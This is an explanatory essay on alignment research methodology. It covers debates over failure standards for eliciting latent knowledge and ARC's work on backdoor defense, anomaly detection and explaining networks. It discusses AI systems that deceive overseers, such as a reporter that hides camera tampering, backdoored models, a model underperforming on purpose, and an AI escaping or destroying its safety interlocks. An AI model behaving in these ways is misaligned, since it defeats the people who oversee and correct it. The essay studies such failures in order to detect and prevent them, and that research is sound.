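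Read literally, ARC's report is stricter than Christiano's earlier post. The post looks for *plausible* failures, while the report requires only that a test case be logically consistent and physically possible, which is Kokotajlo's "ordinary paranoia". But Christiano and colleagues exclude some possible failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana". This reporter would score perfectly on training data from any other year, but they expect realistic regularization to prevent it. They describe the weird counterexamples they do accept as plausible but unlikely.

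### Plausible until shown otherwise

Kokotajlo then asked what counts as "plausible." He pointed out that Christiano's method becomes ordinary paranoia if the word is defined loosely, and typical-case reasoning if it is defined strictly.

Christiano saw no need for a firm line. He replied that plausibility is a spectrum and that he didn't think the worst-case and paranoid grades were very different. He described security mindset as a stopping point further along the same spectrum. The further researchers go in this direction, the more he expects experiments to replace theory.

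Christiano was more definite when Rohin Shah asked him how convincing a failure story must be before he goes back to designing algorithms. He answered that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", which he called a pretty low bar.

In another reply he wrote that something is plausible if and only if there is a plausible way to fill in all the details. This is circular as a definition, but it fits his practice of adding details until he finds a contradiction or is satisfied that there isn't one. Sometimes he can argue that the missing details must exist, for example because a big enough network could certainly compute some quantity, and at other times he is just fairly convinced that they do.

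Computer scientists also start from vague hard cases, such as a graph made of two dense clusters with two edges between them. If somebody doubts the case, the computer scientist can write out every node and edge, which nobody can do for a whole world. Christiano concedes in *My research methodology* that computer scientists therefore have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case.

By his low bar, the physics predictor counts as a counterexample to the complexity penalty unless the builder can find a contradiction in the predictor. The burden of proof matters a great deal because people can neither prove nor refute most claims about networks that don't exist yet. If the breaker had to show that physics predictors were likely, the penalty would stand, because ARC itself doesn't think they are likely.

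For the same reason, Christiano and colleagues let the breaker answer "no" each time the builder suggests a way for people to learn what the predictor knows, until the builder finds a contradiction in these answers.

### Naming the assumption

A builder who finds no contradiction in a story can still discard it under Christiano's rule. To do so, the builder must name an assumption that rules the story out and explain why failure is acceptable if the assumption is false.

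His example is the strategy-stealing assumption. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, AI systems can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while gathering influence and keeping their options open. In their description, people are also content for these systems to handle the basics and otherwise wait until people work out what they want.

A breaker might argue that any AI that protects people must lose to one that doesn't, because protection takes too many resources. The builder can reject this counterexample by citing the strategy-stealing assumption, which makes it clear that the method depends on that assumption.

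The strategy-stealing assumption doesn't exclude the physics predictor, so the builder needs another assumption. Assuming that no trained network simulates particles would exclude it, but Christiano thought a network with an alien and *simpler* model of the world was more realistic. Such a network could also have a *k* of 1,000. To defend the complexity penalty, the builder would have to assume that *k* stays below 100 in every trained network, which is what the two sides were arguing about.

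Stating this assumption is still useful because researchers can then try to measure *k*. It is harder to justify accepting a failure if the assumption were false, since the vault's owner would lose the diamond without knowing it.

A commenter named Holtman thought the field was far too reluctant to add assumptions, and traced this partly to machine learning, where researchers usually assume nothing about the function they want a network to learn. For an AI agent, that function includes how its surroundings behave, so a researcher who assumes nothing about it can't even assume that a powerful oversight body exists.

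Holtman had designed an agent with three safety interlocks, which make it less clever in specific ways so that people can keep control of it. One can always construct a failure for such a design. For example, the agent's world model might wrongly predict that actions that would destroy the interlocks will leave its hardware untouched and produce more paperclips than any other plan. Holtman assumes that the risk of this error is very low, and proposes to support the assumption with simulations and experiments on trained models. He asked Christiano whether his method would allow the assumption.

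It is hard to say whether Christiano's rule should let a builder name assumptions like Holtman's. The strategy-stealing assumption excludes a kind of world, while Holtman's is only that a failure is improbable in a world where it can happen. If the rule allows assumptions like Holtman's, it should also allow "training almost never produces a physics predictor", and it then becomes a realistic standard whose users have to state their assumptions.

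In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris mentions a training method whose designers make the pessimistic assumption that they can't look inside the network at all. They expect to have some tools for looking inside, but they want a method that works without them.

### Counting training runs

Shlegeris argued that when nothing is selecting for bad models, what matters is how common they are. This suggests a frequency standard, though he doesn't formulate one. A proposal would pass if the builder estimated that it fails in less than an agreed share of training runs.

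If a standard limited how often a proposal could fail across training runs, a physics predictor that appeared in one run in a million would hardly matter. With a limit of, say, 1 percent, the complexity penalty would pass unless something else made it fail more often than that. The limit would rule out a penalty that failed in 40 percent of runs, even though the typical-case standard might accept it.

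The estimate can be ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the number. "A 1 percent chance of a physics predictor" could mean that each run has an independent 1 percent chance, depending on the network's random initialization. It could also mean that we are 99 percent sure an architecture never produces physics predictors, but if we are wrong, it produces one every time. The risk for a single run is the same. If engineers train ten predictors and compare them, the chance that all ten are physics predictors is 10⁻²⁰ in the first case and still 1 percent in the second.

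Experiments can put an upper bound on the share of training runs that produce a bad predictor. If 300 independent runs of a small model produce none, we can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of such runs would. But researchers have to be able to recognize a bad predictor and judge whether the result applies to a much larger model, which a company may be able to train only once.

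People with the same evidence can also weigh a scenario differently. Shlegeris expects more gradual growth in capabilities than Yudkowsky does, so he gives less weight to a scenario in which an AI becomes superintelligent during training and uses new physics to escape from a computer with no network connection. He thinks a misaligned AI would probably wait until its developers connected it to the internet.

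### Explaining why training should work

Evan Hubinger, whose work on deceptive alignment Shlegeris cites, made a proposal in 2021 that requires more of the builder. He proposed that anyone who trains a model should write a *training story*, which has two main parts. The training goal describes how the finished model should work internally and why any model that works this way would be safe and useful. The training rationale explains why the training would produce such a model.

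The rationale covers both constraints and nudges. A constraint is a condition that every model training could produce must satisfy, such as fitting the data. A nudge is a reason to expect the intended model rather than another that satisfies the same constraints.

Hubinger illustrates this with a network that recognizes cats. Its designers might expect it to use the same kinds of visual rules as people do. This is a stronger claim than that it will label pictures correctly, and easier to refute. There was already evidence that image networks often rely on different cues from people.

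In ELK, the training goal is a direct translator. Both the translator and the human simulator satisfy the constraint of fitting people's answers, so the builder also needs a nudge toward the translator. ARC's baseline strategy relies only on the hope that translation is the most natural way to answer questions. The complexity penalty is a more definite nudge if *k* is below 100.

In ARC's game, the builder may argue that a scenario is implausible, but may not dismiss a possible predictor merely because it is unlikely. In a training story, the builder may argue that gradient descent is unlikely to produce the physics predictor, for example because it would usually first find a rougher model of whole objects, which takes far less computation. If that argument is sound, the physics predictor no longer counts against the penalty. Without such an argument, the story is incomplete, even if nobody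 expects a physics predictor.

Hubinger also asks what happens when part of a training story is wrong. The complexity penalty selects the translator when *k* is 99 and the human simulator when *k* is 101, so a small error about *k* can result in a dishonest reporter instead of an honest one.

Some rationales leave more room for error than others. An argument about which models gradient descent tends to produce has to be right before training begins, because nothing in the argument would reveal a mistake. If engineers also inspect the network during training, they can stop if it develops unexpectedly. They might notice that a physics predictor contains nothing resembling an object. They would have more trouble noticing that a network had something like an object but used it in an unfamiliar way.

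*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related kind of argument for companies and regulators deciding whether to train or deploy an advanced AI system. A safety case is a structured rationale for believing that a system is *unlikely* to cause a catastrophe. One way to make the case is to show that the system is incapable of causing one. If a physics predictor and the machinery it controls were too weak to do much damage, this argument would succeed even with a dishonest reporter, and the builder would have shown that the vault was safe to use without solving ELK.

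### Relying on the structure of trained networks

Collin Burns, who had just published a method for finding what a language model treats as true, departed most directly from ARC's standard. In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) writes that his problem resembles ELK in many ways but that he is happy to take a "non-worst-case" empirical perspective. He suspects that incidental properties of trained networks will be very helpful for solving it, and possibly necessary. He does not argue that worst-case ELK is impossible.

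His method, Contrast-Consistent Search, turns a question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no". It then looks for a direction in the model's activations that assigns each statement a probability of being true. The two probabilities should add up to about 1, and one of them should be high. The search uses no human labels, so it can't copy labelling mistakes.

Burns's argument relies on the claims that features are often simple directions in a network and that truth is useful to a model that predicts text. He expects a network to contain only a few features that behave like truth, such as what the model believes and what a human would say. Choosing among them might take one to three more bits of information. He thinks that needing even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different.

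The physics predictor may not have any such feature, because it never evaluates whether the sentence "the diamond is in the room" is true. Burns worried about a similar case, in which a model has superhuman beliefs but doesn't connect them to language. He compared this with MuZero, a game-playing program whose concepts aren't connected to words. He thought developers could probably handle such a case by prompting the model suitably or changing its training slightly, so for him the physics predictor would not be a reason to reject the method.

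Burns also asks why a result about GPT-3 should apply to a much more capable successor. For this reason he prefers methods without human supervision. People can label easy questions but not superhuman ones, whereas a method that never uses labels may work in much the same way on both. He admits that current and later models could still differ in an important way, because current models might represent only what a human would say is true, while later ones might also represent what they themselves believe.

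One could tell these two features apart with questions that are too hard for people. On these questions, the human feature should be close to 50 percent, while the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 100. This test would not work on the hacked camera in the SmartVault, because people are confident that the diamond is there. The builder would have to identify the right feature on questions where people know they don't know the answer, and hope that the same feature is correct about the hack.

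A later reviewer wrote below the post that the method had not held up very well. It had outperformed asking the model directly by about 4 percentage points on average, but follow-up studies found that it often detected features other than truth and was very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The reviewer also mentioned a proof that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's consistency condition.

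A classifier could look only at whether a question has an even number of words. If the number is even, the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0, and otherwise it does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always high, but they don't depend on which answer is true.

A breaker could have described this classifier without training anything, so researchers who rely on the structure of real networks can still learn from counterexamples that are merely possible. Each one shows which property of real networks their method depends on. This method works only if truth stands out more than the other features that pass the same test, and the follow-up studies suggest that it often does not.

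The reviewer guessed that worst-case ELK is very hard but still recommended working on the average case. Experiments can measure how closely a simple direction in an existing network matches the truth.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

All of these standards require somebody to make a judgment about models that don't exist yet.

| Standard | Does the physics predictor count? | Who judges | Evidence about future models |
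|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible until shown otherwise | Yes | Whoever examines the failure story | None, as long as nobody finds a contradiction |
| Named assumption | Yes, until an assumption excludes it | The builder, in a form that others can dispute | Whatever supports the assumption |
| Share of training runs | Hardly, if it is rare | Whoever makes the estimate | Earlier runs, mostly of smaller models |
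| Training story | Yes, unless the builder can explain why training avoids it | The builder and any reviewers | Theories of what training favors, and inspection during training |
| Burns's empirical approach | As a difficulty to work around | The researchers who choose the experiments | Patterns in current networks |

A reviewer of *My research methodology* praised Christiano for making clear which parts of his work are technical and which are judgment calls. The reviewer counted the standard for a plausible failure story as a judgment call.

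Experienced researchers disagree even about how to describe a failure mode. Christiano originally called an AI deceiving its designers and resisting correction an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode." Yudkowsky objected that this was a bizarre description of something that happens by default when one optimizes for almost anything.

Christiano changed the sentence because two people had found it misleading. He compared the failure to opening a malicious zip file that makes a computer record every keystroke and send the record to a stranger. That is a strange and extreme way for a program to fail, and good code should prevent it, but in some sense it is what happens by default if nobody takes precautions. A failure can be strange without being unlikely, so calling the physics predictor "weird" does not settle whether a builder may ignore it.

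Named assumptions and training stories have an advantage here because they record what the builder expects. If a builder writes that *k* will stay below 100, or that a network will represent objects much as people do, others can check the claim once the network exists. The builder can't check it in advance, but developers can refuse to use the predictor until someone has.

This works best for a predictor as distinctive as one that simulates particles. In the messy networks that worry Christiano and colleagues most, an inspector could mistake something else for a concept of a diamond.

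## Formal substitutes for "plausible"

A builder and a breaker can argue indefinitely about whether a physics predictor is plausible. If they first agreed on an exact class of networks, one of them might be able to prove that a method works on all or most networks in the class. Since 2022, ARC has worked toward several exact statements of this kind, which differ in what the breaker may choose and what the builder can see.

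### Backdoors with a random trigger

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers, and normally on almost all others. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. In ELK, scenes with hidden tampering are like triggers for the human simulator.

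Their game starts with a class of functions that take a string of *n* bits and output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function *f* from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but may disagree with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
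4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description and see its outputs on random inputs.

A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does. The attacker may pick the worst functions in the class but does not control the trigger.

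Without this restriction, the defender could do no better than guess in some very simple classes. One example is the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, when all inputs are equally likely. An attacker who saw the trigger before choosing *f* could remove a backdoor instead of inserting one, by picking an *f* that outputs 1 only on the trigger and an *f\** that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given *f* or *f\**, the defender would get a function that outputs 1 only on a random input, together with an unrelated random input.

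In the actual game, the attacker must choose *f* first. *f* then almost certainly outputs 0 on the random trigger, so *f\** must output 1 there. The defender wins nearly every time by rejecting any function that outputs 1 on the input that came with it.

### Learning as a defense

If the defender has unlimited computation, the result depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. A class with VC dimension 3, for example, has some three inputs on which its functions produce all eight patterns from 000 to 111. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for large VC dimensions, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

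max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε)),

where Θ stands for a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in ten million, VC × ε is 0.0001 and the defender nearly always wins. If the backdoor changes one input in 1,000, VC × ε is 1 and the defender may be reduced to guessing. The attacker can then use 1,000 inputs on which every pattern is possible and flip a single output. The new pattern looks as normal as the old one.

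The defender wins in the favorable case by learning the function again. The defender takes a sample small enough that it probably contains no input the backdoor changed, then uses it to predict the function's output on the suspicious input. If the backdoor changed one input in ten million, a sample of two million has at most a 20 percent chance of including a changed input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the function if most predictions disagree with its actual output on the suspicious input.

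The general version of this method takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in the class from random examples. The defender can use that algorithm, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false, at least if programs may consult a shared random function. In that setting, Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

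They also found a defense for decision trees that needs no learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf *k* steps down receives one input in 2ᵏ. The defender checks the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may change at most one input in 2⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. Suppose also that the trigger reaches a leaf at depth *a* in the original tree and depth *b* in the backdoored one. At least one input in 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ reaches both leaves, and the trees disagree on all such inputs, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. One of the two leaves is therefore at least 20 steps down. A random input goes that deep in the original tree less than 0.1 percent of the time, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in the backdoored tree. The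 defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

Christiano and colleagues call a defense mechanistic if it uses *how* a function computed its output, as this one does. They have few other examples.

### What the random trigger leaves out

Cryptographic work shows that, under standard assumptions, some networks can contain hidden behavior that no efficient inspection can detect. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce the deliberate construction in their proof, but much more plausible that it would produce networks that are hard to read in a looser sense. But people can examine the whole training process, which might give them enough information to find what triggers the hidden behavior.

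They also point out a flaw in their analogy. A deceptive model's trigger need not be random, since the bad behavior comes from the architecture and the training data. They are particularly uneasy about defenses based on learning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model.

A guarantee about random triggers covers even the worst function in a class, but it doesn't cover cases where a planner, such as the SmartVault's, searches for that function's mistakes.

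### From reporters to explanations

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved away from training a reporter, and its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* takes a different approach to the hacked camera. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, describes this approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025).

People collect a large and varied set of scenes in which nobody could have tampered with the cameras. An algorithm looks for an explanation of why the cameras show a diamond in these scenes, and the explanation always involves the diamond being there. When the vault is in use, another algorithm compares the model's internal activity with this explanation and raises an alarm if the cameras are going to show a diamond for some other reason.

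The plan in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* doesn't require translating the model's concepts into human ones, so the breaker can't win just by making the translation longer than a model of a human. The breaker can still attack the explanations. The plan has three hard parts: defining an explanation formally, finding explanations that are specific enough, and checking whether a particular event happened because of a given explanation. ARC considered finding the explanations the main technical risk because it had no simple argument that this was feasible.

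The strict standard applied here too. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers two mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart. ARC conceded that a pathological example of such a pair might interest only theorists, but thought the example would be particularly important for ARC's own research.

Nobody has yet turned the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) hope for anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture about any class of networks, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account. ARC has mostly set this work aside while it tries to explain why models get a low loss.

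### The no-coincidence conjecture

All of this assumes that explanations exist. ARC bases this assumption on a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11 percent of the decimal digits of pi instead of 10 percent, mathematicians would expect to find out why, even if they couldn't prove it.

Eric Neyman turned this idea into an exact conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate sends different inputs to different outputs, so one can always work backwards. For a reversible circuit *C* with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, let *P*(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm *V*, which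 receives a circuit *C* and an advice string π, such that:

- for all *C* with property *P*, there exists a π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, for which *V*(*C*, π) = 1;
- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits *C*, no such π exists.

"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power, and an output of 1 means that *V* accepts.

A circuit that shuffled its inputs at random would almost certainly not have property *P*. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. *P* holds only if none of them does, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵, so a circuit with this property ought to have some structure that explains it.

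Two six-bit circuits (*n* = 2) illustrate the conditions. Circuit A always flips the sixth bit, so an input ending in 00 gives an output ending in 01. Circuit B flips the fifth bit if the first bit is 0 and the sixth bit if the first bit is 1, so an input ending in 00 gives an output ending in 10 or 01. Both circuits have property *P*, but for different reasons.

| Condition | What it means | Example |
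|---|---|---|
| There exists *V* | One algorithm has to handle every circuit | An algorithm that only looks for a bit that always flips accepts A but misses B, so it fails |
| For all *C* with property *P* | There are no exceptions, even for circuits that somebody designed to be baffling | *V* must be able to accept A, B and every other circuit with the property |
| There exists π | Somebody may give *V* the explanation | For B, π could state that the first bit decides which of the last two bits flips |
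| For 99 percent of random circuits, no π exists | *V* must be hard to talk into accepting a circuit | An algorithm that accepts everything fails |

Because of the limit on its length, π cannot list what happens to every relevant input, since there are about 10⁶⁰ of them when *n* = 100.

*V* may still accept some circuits that lack property *P*. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any visible pattern. By the same kind of estimate, it has about a 37 percent chance of having *P*. *V* must accept every such circuit that has *P*, and the unchanged bits are the only structure it can use, so it should also accept those that lack *P*. An explanation in this sense makes a property plausible without proving it.

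Because it tolerates some error, the conjecture is much weaker than the claim in complexity theory that NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever a search problem of a certain broad kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. The two would be equivalent if the conjecture's 99 percent were 100 percent.

In discussions of the conjecture, ARC researcher Neyman reported that in experiments with small reversible circuits that had the property, the reason was immediately obvious from the circuit. Hilton, also of ARC, explained which coincidences need no reason. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1 percent chance, about ten should occur by luck. ARC expects a reason only when such coincidences happen much more often than that. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that with one plausible extra assumption,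 even a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

For ELK, the conjecture would be encouraging because it doesn't exclude any circuit for being unlikely. If it carried over to networks, even a very strange predictor described by a breaker would have an explanation, as long as it forecasts well. However, the conjecture doesn't guarantee that anyone can *find* π, and it concerns a property of circuits that is different from a network's loss. ARC cares mostly about the general idea, and wrote that it might lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction if the conjecture proved false.

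### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very skeptical of its plans. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he puts the chance that the full plan works at about zero, while his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent. He doubts even the informal principle about coincidences. The potential counterexample that worried him most was the Hadamard conjecture, a fairly simple statement that most mathematicians believed but for which ARC could find no simple argument.

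Several of Matolcsi's objections concern the demand for a method that works in every case. One involves a fast chess network and a slow program that finds the best move by searching every possible continuation. The two often choose the same move, and ARC would like to detect, without running the slow program, when the network deliberately plays badly. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi calls this clearly infeasible in the worst case, because he can't imagine how to match the network's activity with parts of such a search. He finds the more realistic cases similarly hopeless, so a weaker standard would not remove this objection.

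The worst-case aim matters more for harmless surprises. Suppose no training scene contained nanobots, and a robber then sends a swarm of them to steal the diamond. The vault's AI shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond is safe, but for a reason the explanation doesn't cover, so the detector may raise a false alarm. Others at ARC expected such false alarms only in outlandish cases, while Matolcsi thought a slightly different drill might be enough to cause one. They agreed that a worst-case solution needs a way to handle these false alarms, however rare they are.

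ARC's proposal relied on half-finished tampering looking odd. If an AI fakes the pictures from two cameras, removing half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty pedestal. Removing half of an honest AI's actions might let the robber win, but the cameras would still agree. The proposal fails if the robber is also trying to fake the pictures. An honest AI that defends only half the cameras leaves the robber free to fake the rest, so the AI looks as if it tampered with them. Matolcsi knew of no solution to this.

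Rare triggers cause a similar problem. ARC wants to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic when the probability is too low to measure by testing. Matolcsi's *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) describes Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular enormous number. Nobody can put those factors in a test today, so any realistic estimate of the danger will be astronomically small, and training against it will hardly change the model. ARC acknowledged that it would need something more sophisticated for the worst case, but Matolcsi thought a better way to train against rare failures could still be very useful in practice.

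### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Matolcsi's greatest worry applies to ordinary networks too. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appeared together in its training data. The model contains no deeper reason, so an explanation has to include this as a brute fact. But an explanation that can also include "the model behaves nicely when asked" as a brute fact is useless for detecting deception. Matolcsi called these facts empirical regularities and doubted that ARC could separate the harmless ones from the rest.

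An explanation can also go too deep. A model might represent that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without representing that gravity causes both. An algorithm for explaining these facts could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the deception.

In a reply below the post, one ARC researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities, since any worrying model will have learned from real data. Another, who had returned to ARC, went further in 2026, saying that ARC now wants to explain *everything* in a purely computational system. If a chess network is 96.2 percent less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to predict that figure from the network more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about the outside data, such as which words follow "Barack", may remain unexplained, and ARC would prefer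 the simplest set of such facts that accounts for the network's performance. "The model always behaves nicely" would be a very poor fact to leave unexplained, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

The same researcher thought ARC no longer had to decide which parts of a network to explain first. A trillion-parameter network should have one explanation of about the same size, with unimportant details left to the computation that uses the explanation. This target is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, but also more ambitious.

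### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can test its progress on this target by comparing its methods with sampling. People normally estimate a network's average output by running it on many random inputs and taking the mean. ARC wants to do at least as well by working from the weights. *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the possible benefit with a model that causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

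The general claim is the *matching sampling principle*. For every architecture there exists an estimator *G*, and for all settings of the parameters θ there exists an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

1. *G* takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, up to a constant factor.
2. *G*'s squared error is no larger than the expected squared error from sampling with 1/ε² runs, on average over random questions about the network.
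3. *G* is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, for example, *G* has to compete with 10,000 samples. The average is over random questions because π could otherwise contain the one number that *G* has to estimate.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that an estimate should never rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. Suppose an explanation suggests an average output of 0, and *G* then checks 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 on each. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator adjusts only for the 100 inputs it has checked, so with 2ⁿ inputs its estimate is 100/2ⁿ until someone gives a reason why the others should also give 1.

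This version of the principle covers every network, but π might be impossible to find. A second version, "train and explain", addresses this by requiring that every training algorithm have an explaining algorithm that takes about as long and builds π while training builds the network. The error must now be small on average over both the questions and the random choices made in training.

This comes closer than any of ARC's other formal statements to replacing "plausible". To win, the breaker must now name a training algorithm that produces a physics predictor often enough to matter, not just describe such a predictor. If the predictor appeared in one run in a million and made the squared error 1,000 times the permitted amount, it would contribute only 0.1 percent of the permitted average. If an algorithm produced it in every run, its error would count in full, but the explaining algorithm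 could track the predictor's development.

### Which networks the results cover

The proofs so far cover much narrower classes.

| Problem | Which weights are random | Which weights are chosen or trained | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that a one-layer network outputs only zeros | All | None | ARC reported an algorithm that competes with sampling in theory and practice |
| The average output of a wide network of fixed depth | All | None | Proof for one family of networks, and experiments on another |
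| The average output of a two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer | First layer | Second layer | Substantial but incomplete, as of 2025 |

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof for wide networks. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The paper's algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the activations layer by layer. It describes each distribution with cumulants. The simplest cumulants are averages and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from a Gaussian, or bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes longer but gives a better estimate.

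For a network of width *n*, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to only *n*/ε² when ε² is at most about 1/*n*². With a width of 1,000 and ε² = 10⁻⁶, that is 10⁹ steps instead of 10¹², ignoring constant factors. The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers, a large width and polynomial activation functions.

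The experiments used ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew for rarer events, which is encouraging for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center has since started a public contest to improve on these algorithms.

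The theorem guarantees a small error on average over networks with random weights. Training moves a network away from random weights, so the guarantee may not apply to trained networks. ARC's work on two-layer networks shows that this is a real obstacle. If the second layer can be chosen freely, the high-order cumulants can be the largest, so ARC doesn't expect the method for random networks to work. When ARC described the problem in 2025, it was still developing another method, which uses π. There is no comparable theorem for networks as complicated as those in *AlgZoo*, let alone a SmartVault predictor.

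### Whether ARC still wants a method for every network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has relaxed part of its original aim. Unlike the strict standard, "train and explain" permits failures too rare to affect the average. ARC's 2026 overview also states the matching sampling principle for the average case, over random instances of an architecture.

The overview's author hopes to extend the approach to trained networks by turning worst cases into average ones. A network that looks very unusual among random networks may look typical once we know what produced it. For example, the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero. ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and the author regards continued failure to find good toy examples as a serious warning sign.

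ARC also no longer tries to handle every finished network from its weights alone. The author considers standard mechanistic analysis hopeless in the worst case, because weights can hide what a network does, and thinks people have to watch the training process to get reliable results. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the builder in the ELK game could always use the training process.

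The aim is still universal in other respects. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he came back as executive director, Christiano bets that *all* computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. He gives less than even odds to his second bet, that finding explanations for networks is not much harder than training them. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. According to the 2026 reply to Matolcsi, ARC hopes to align AI systems built in the current paradigm but offers no guarantee about systems that those AIs might build.

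Even if ARC achieved "train and explain" for every training algorithm, it would still have to solve the original hacked-camera problem. An estimator can predict how often a catastrophe detector will raise an alarm, but a clever enough model might fool the detector. The owner of a SmartVault could then get a very accurate estimate of how often the diamond will appear to be missing, rather than how often it will be missing. ARC plans to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of its work that it has not yet stated exactly.
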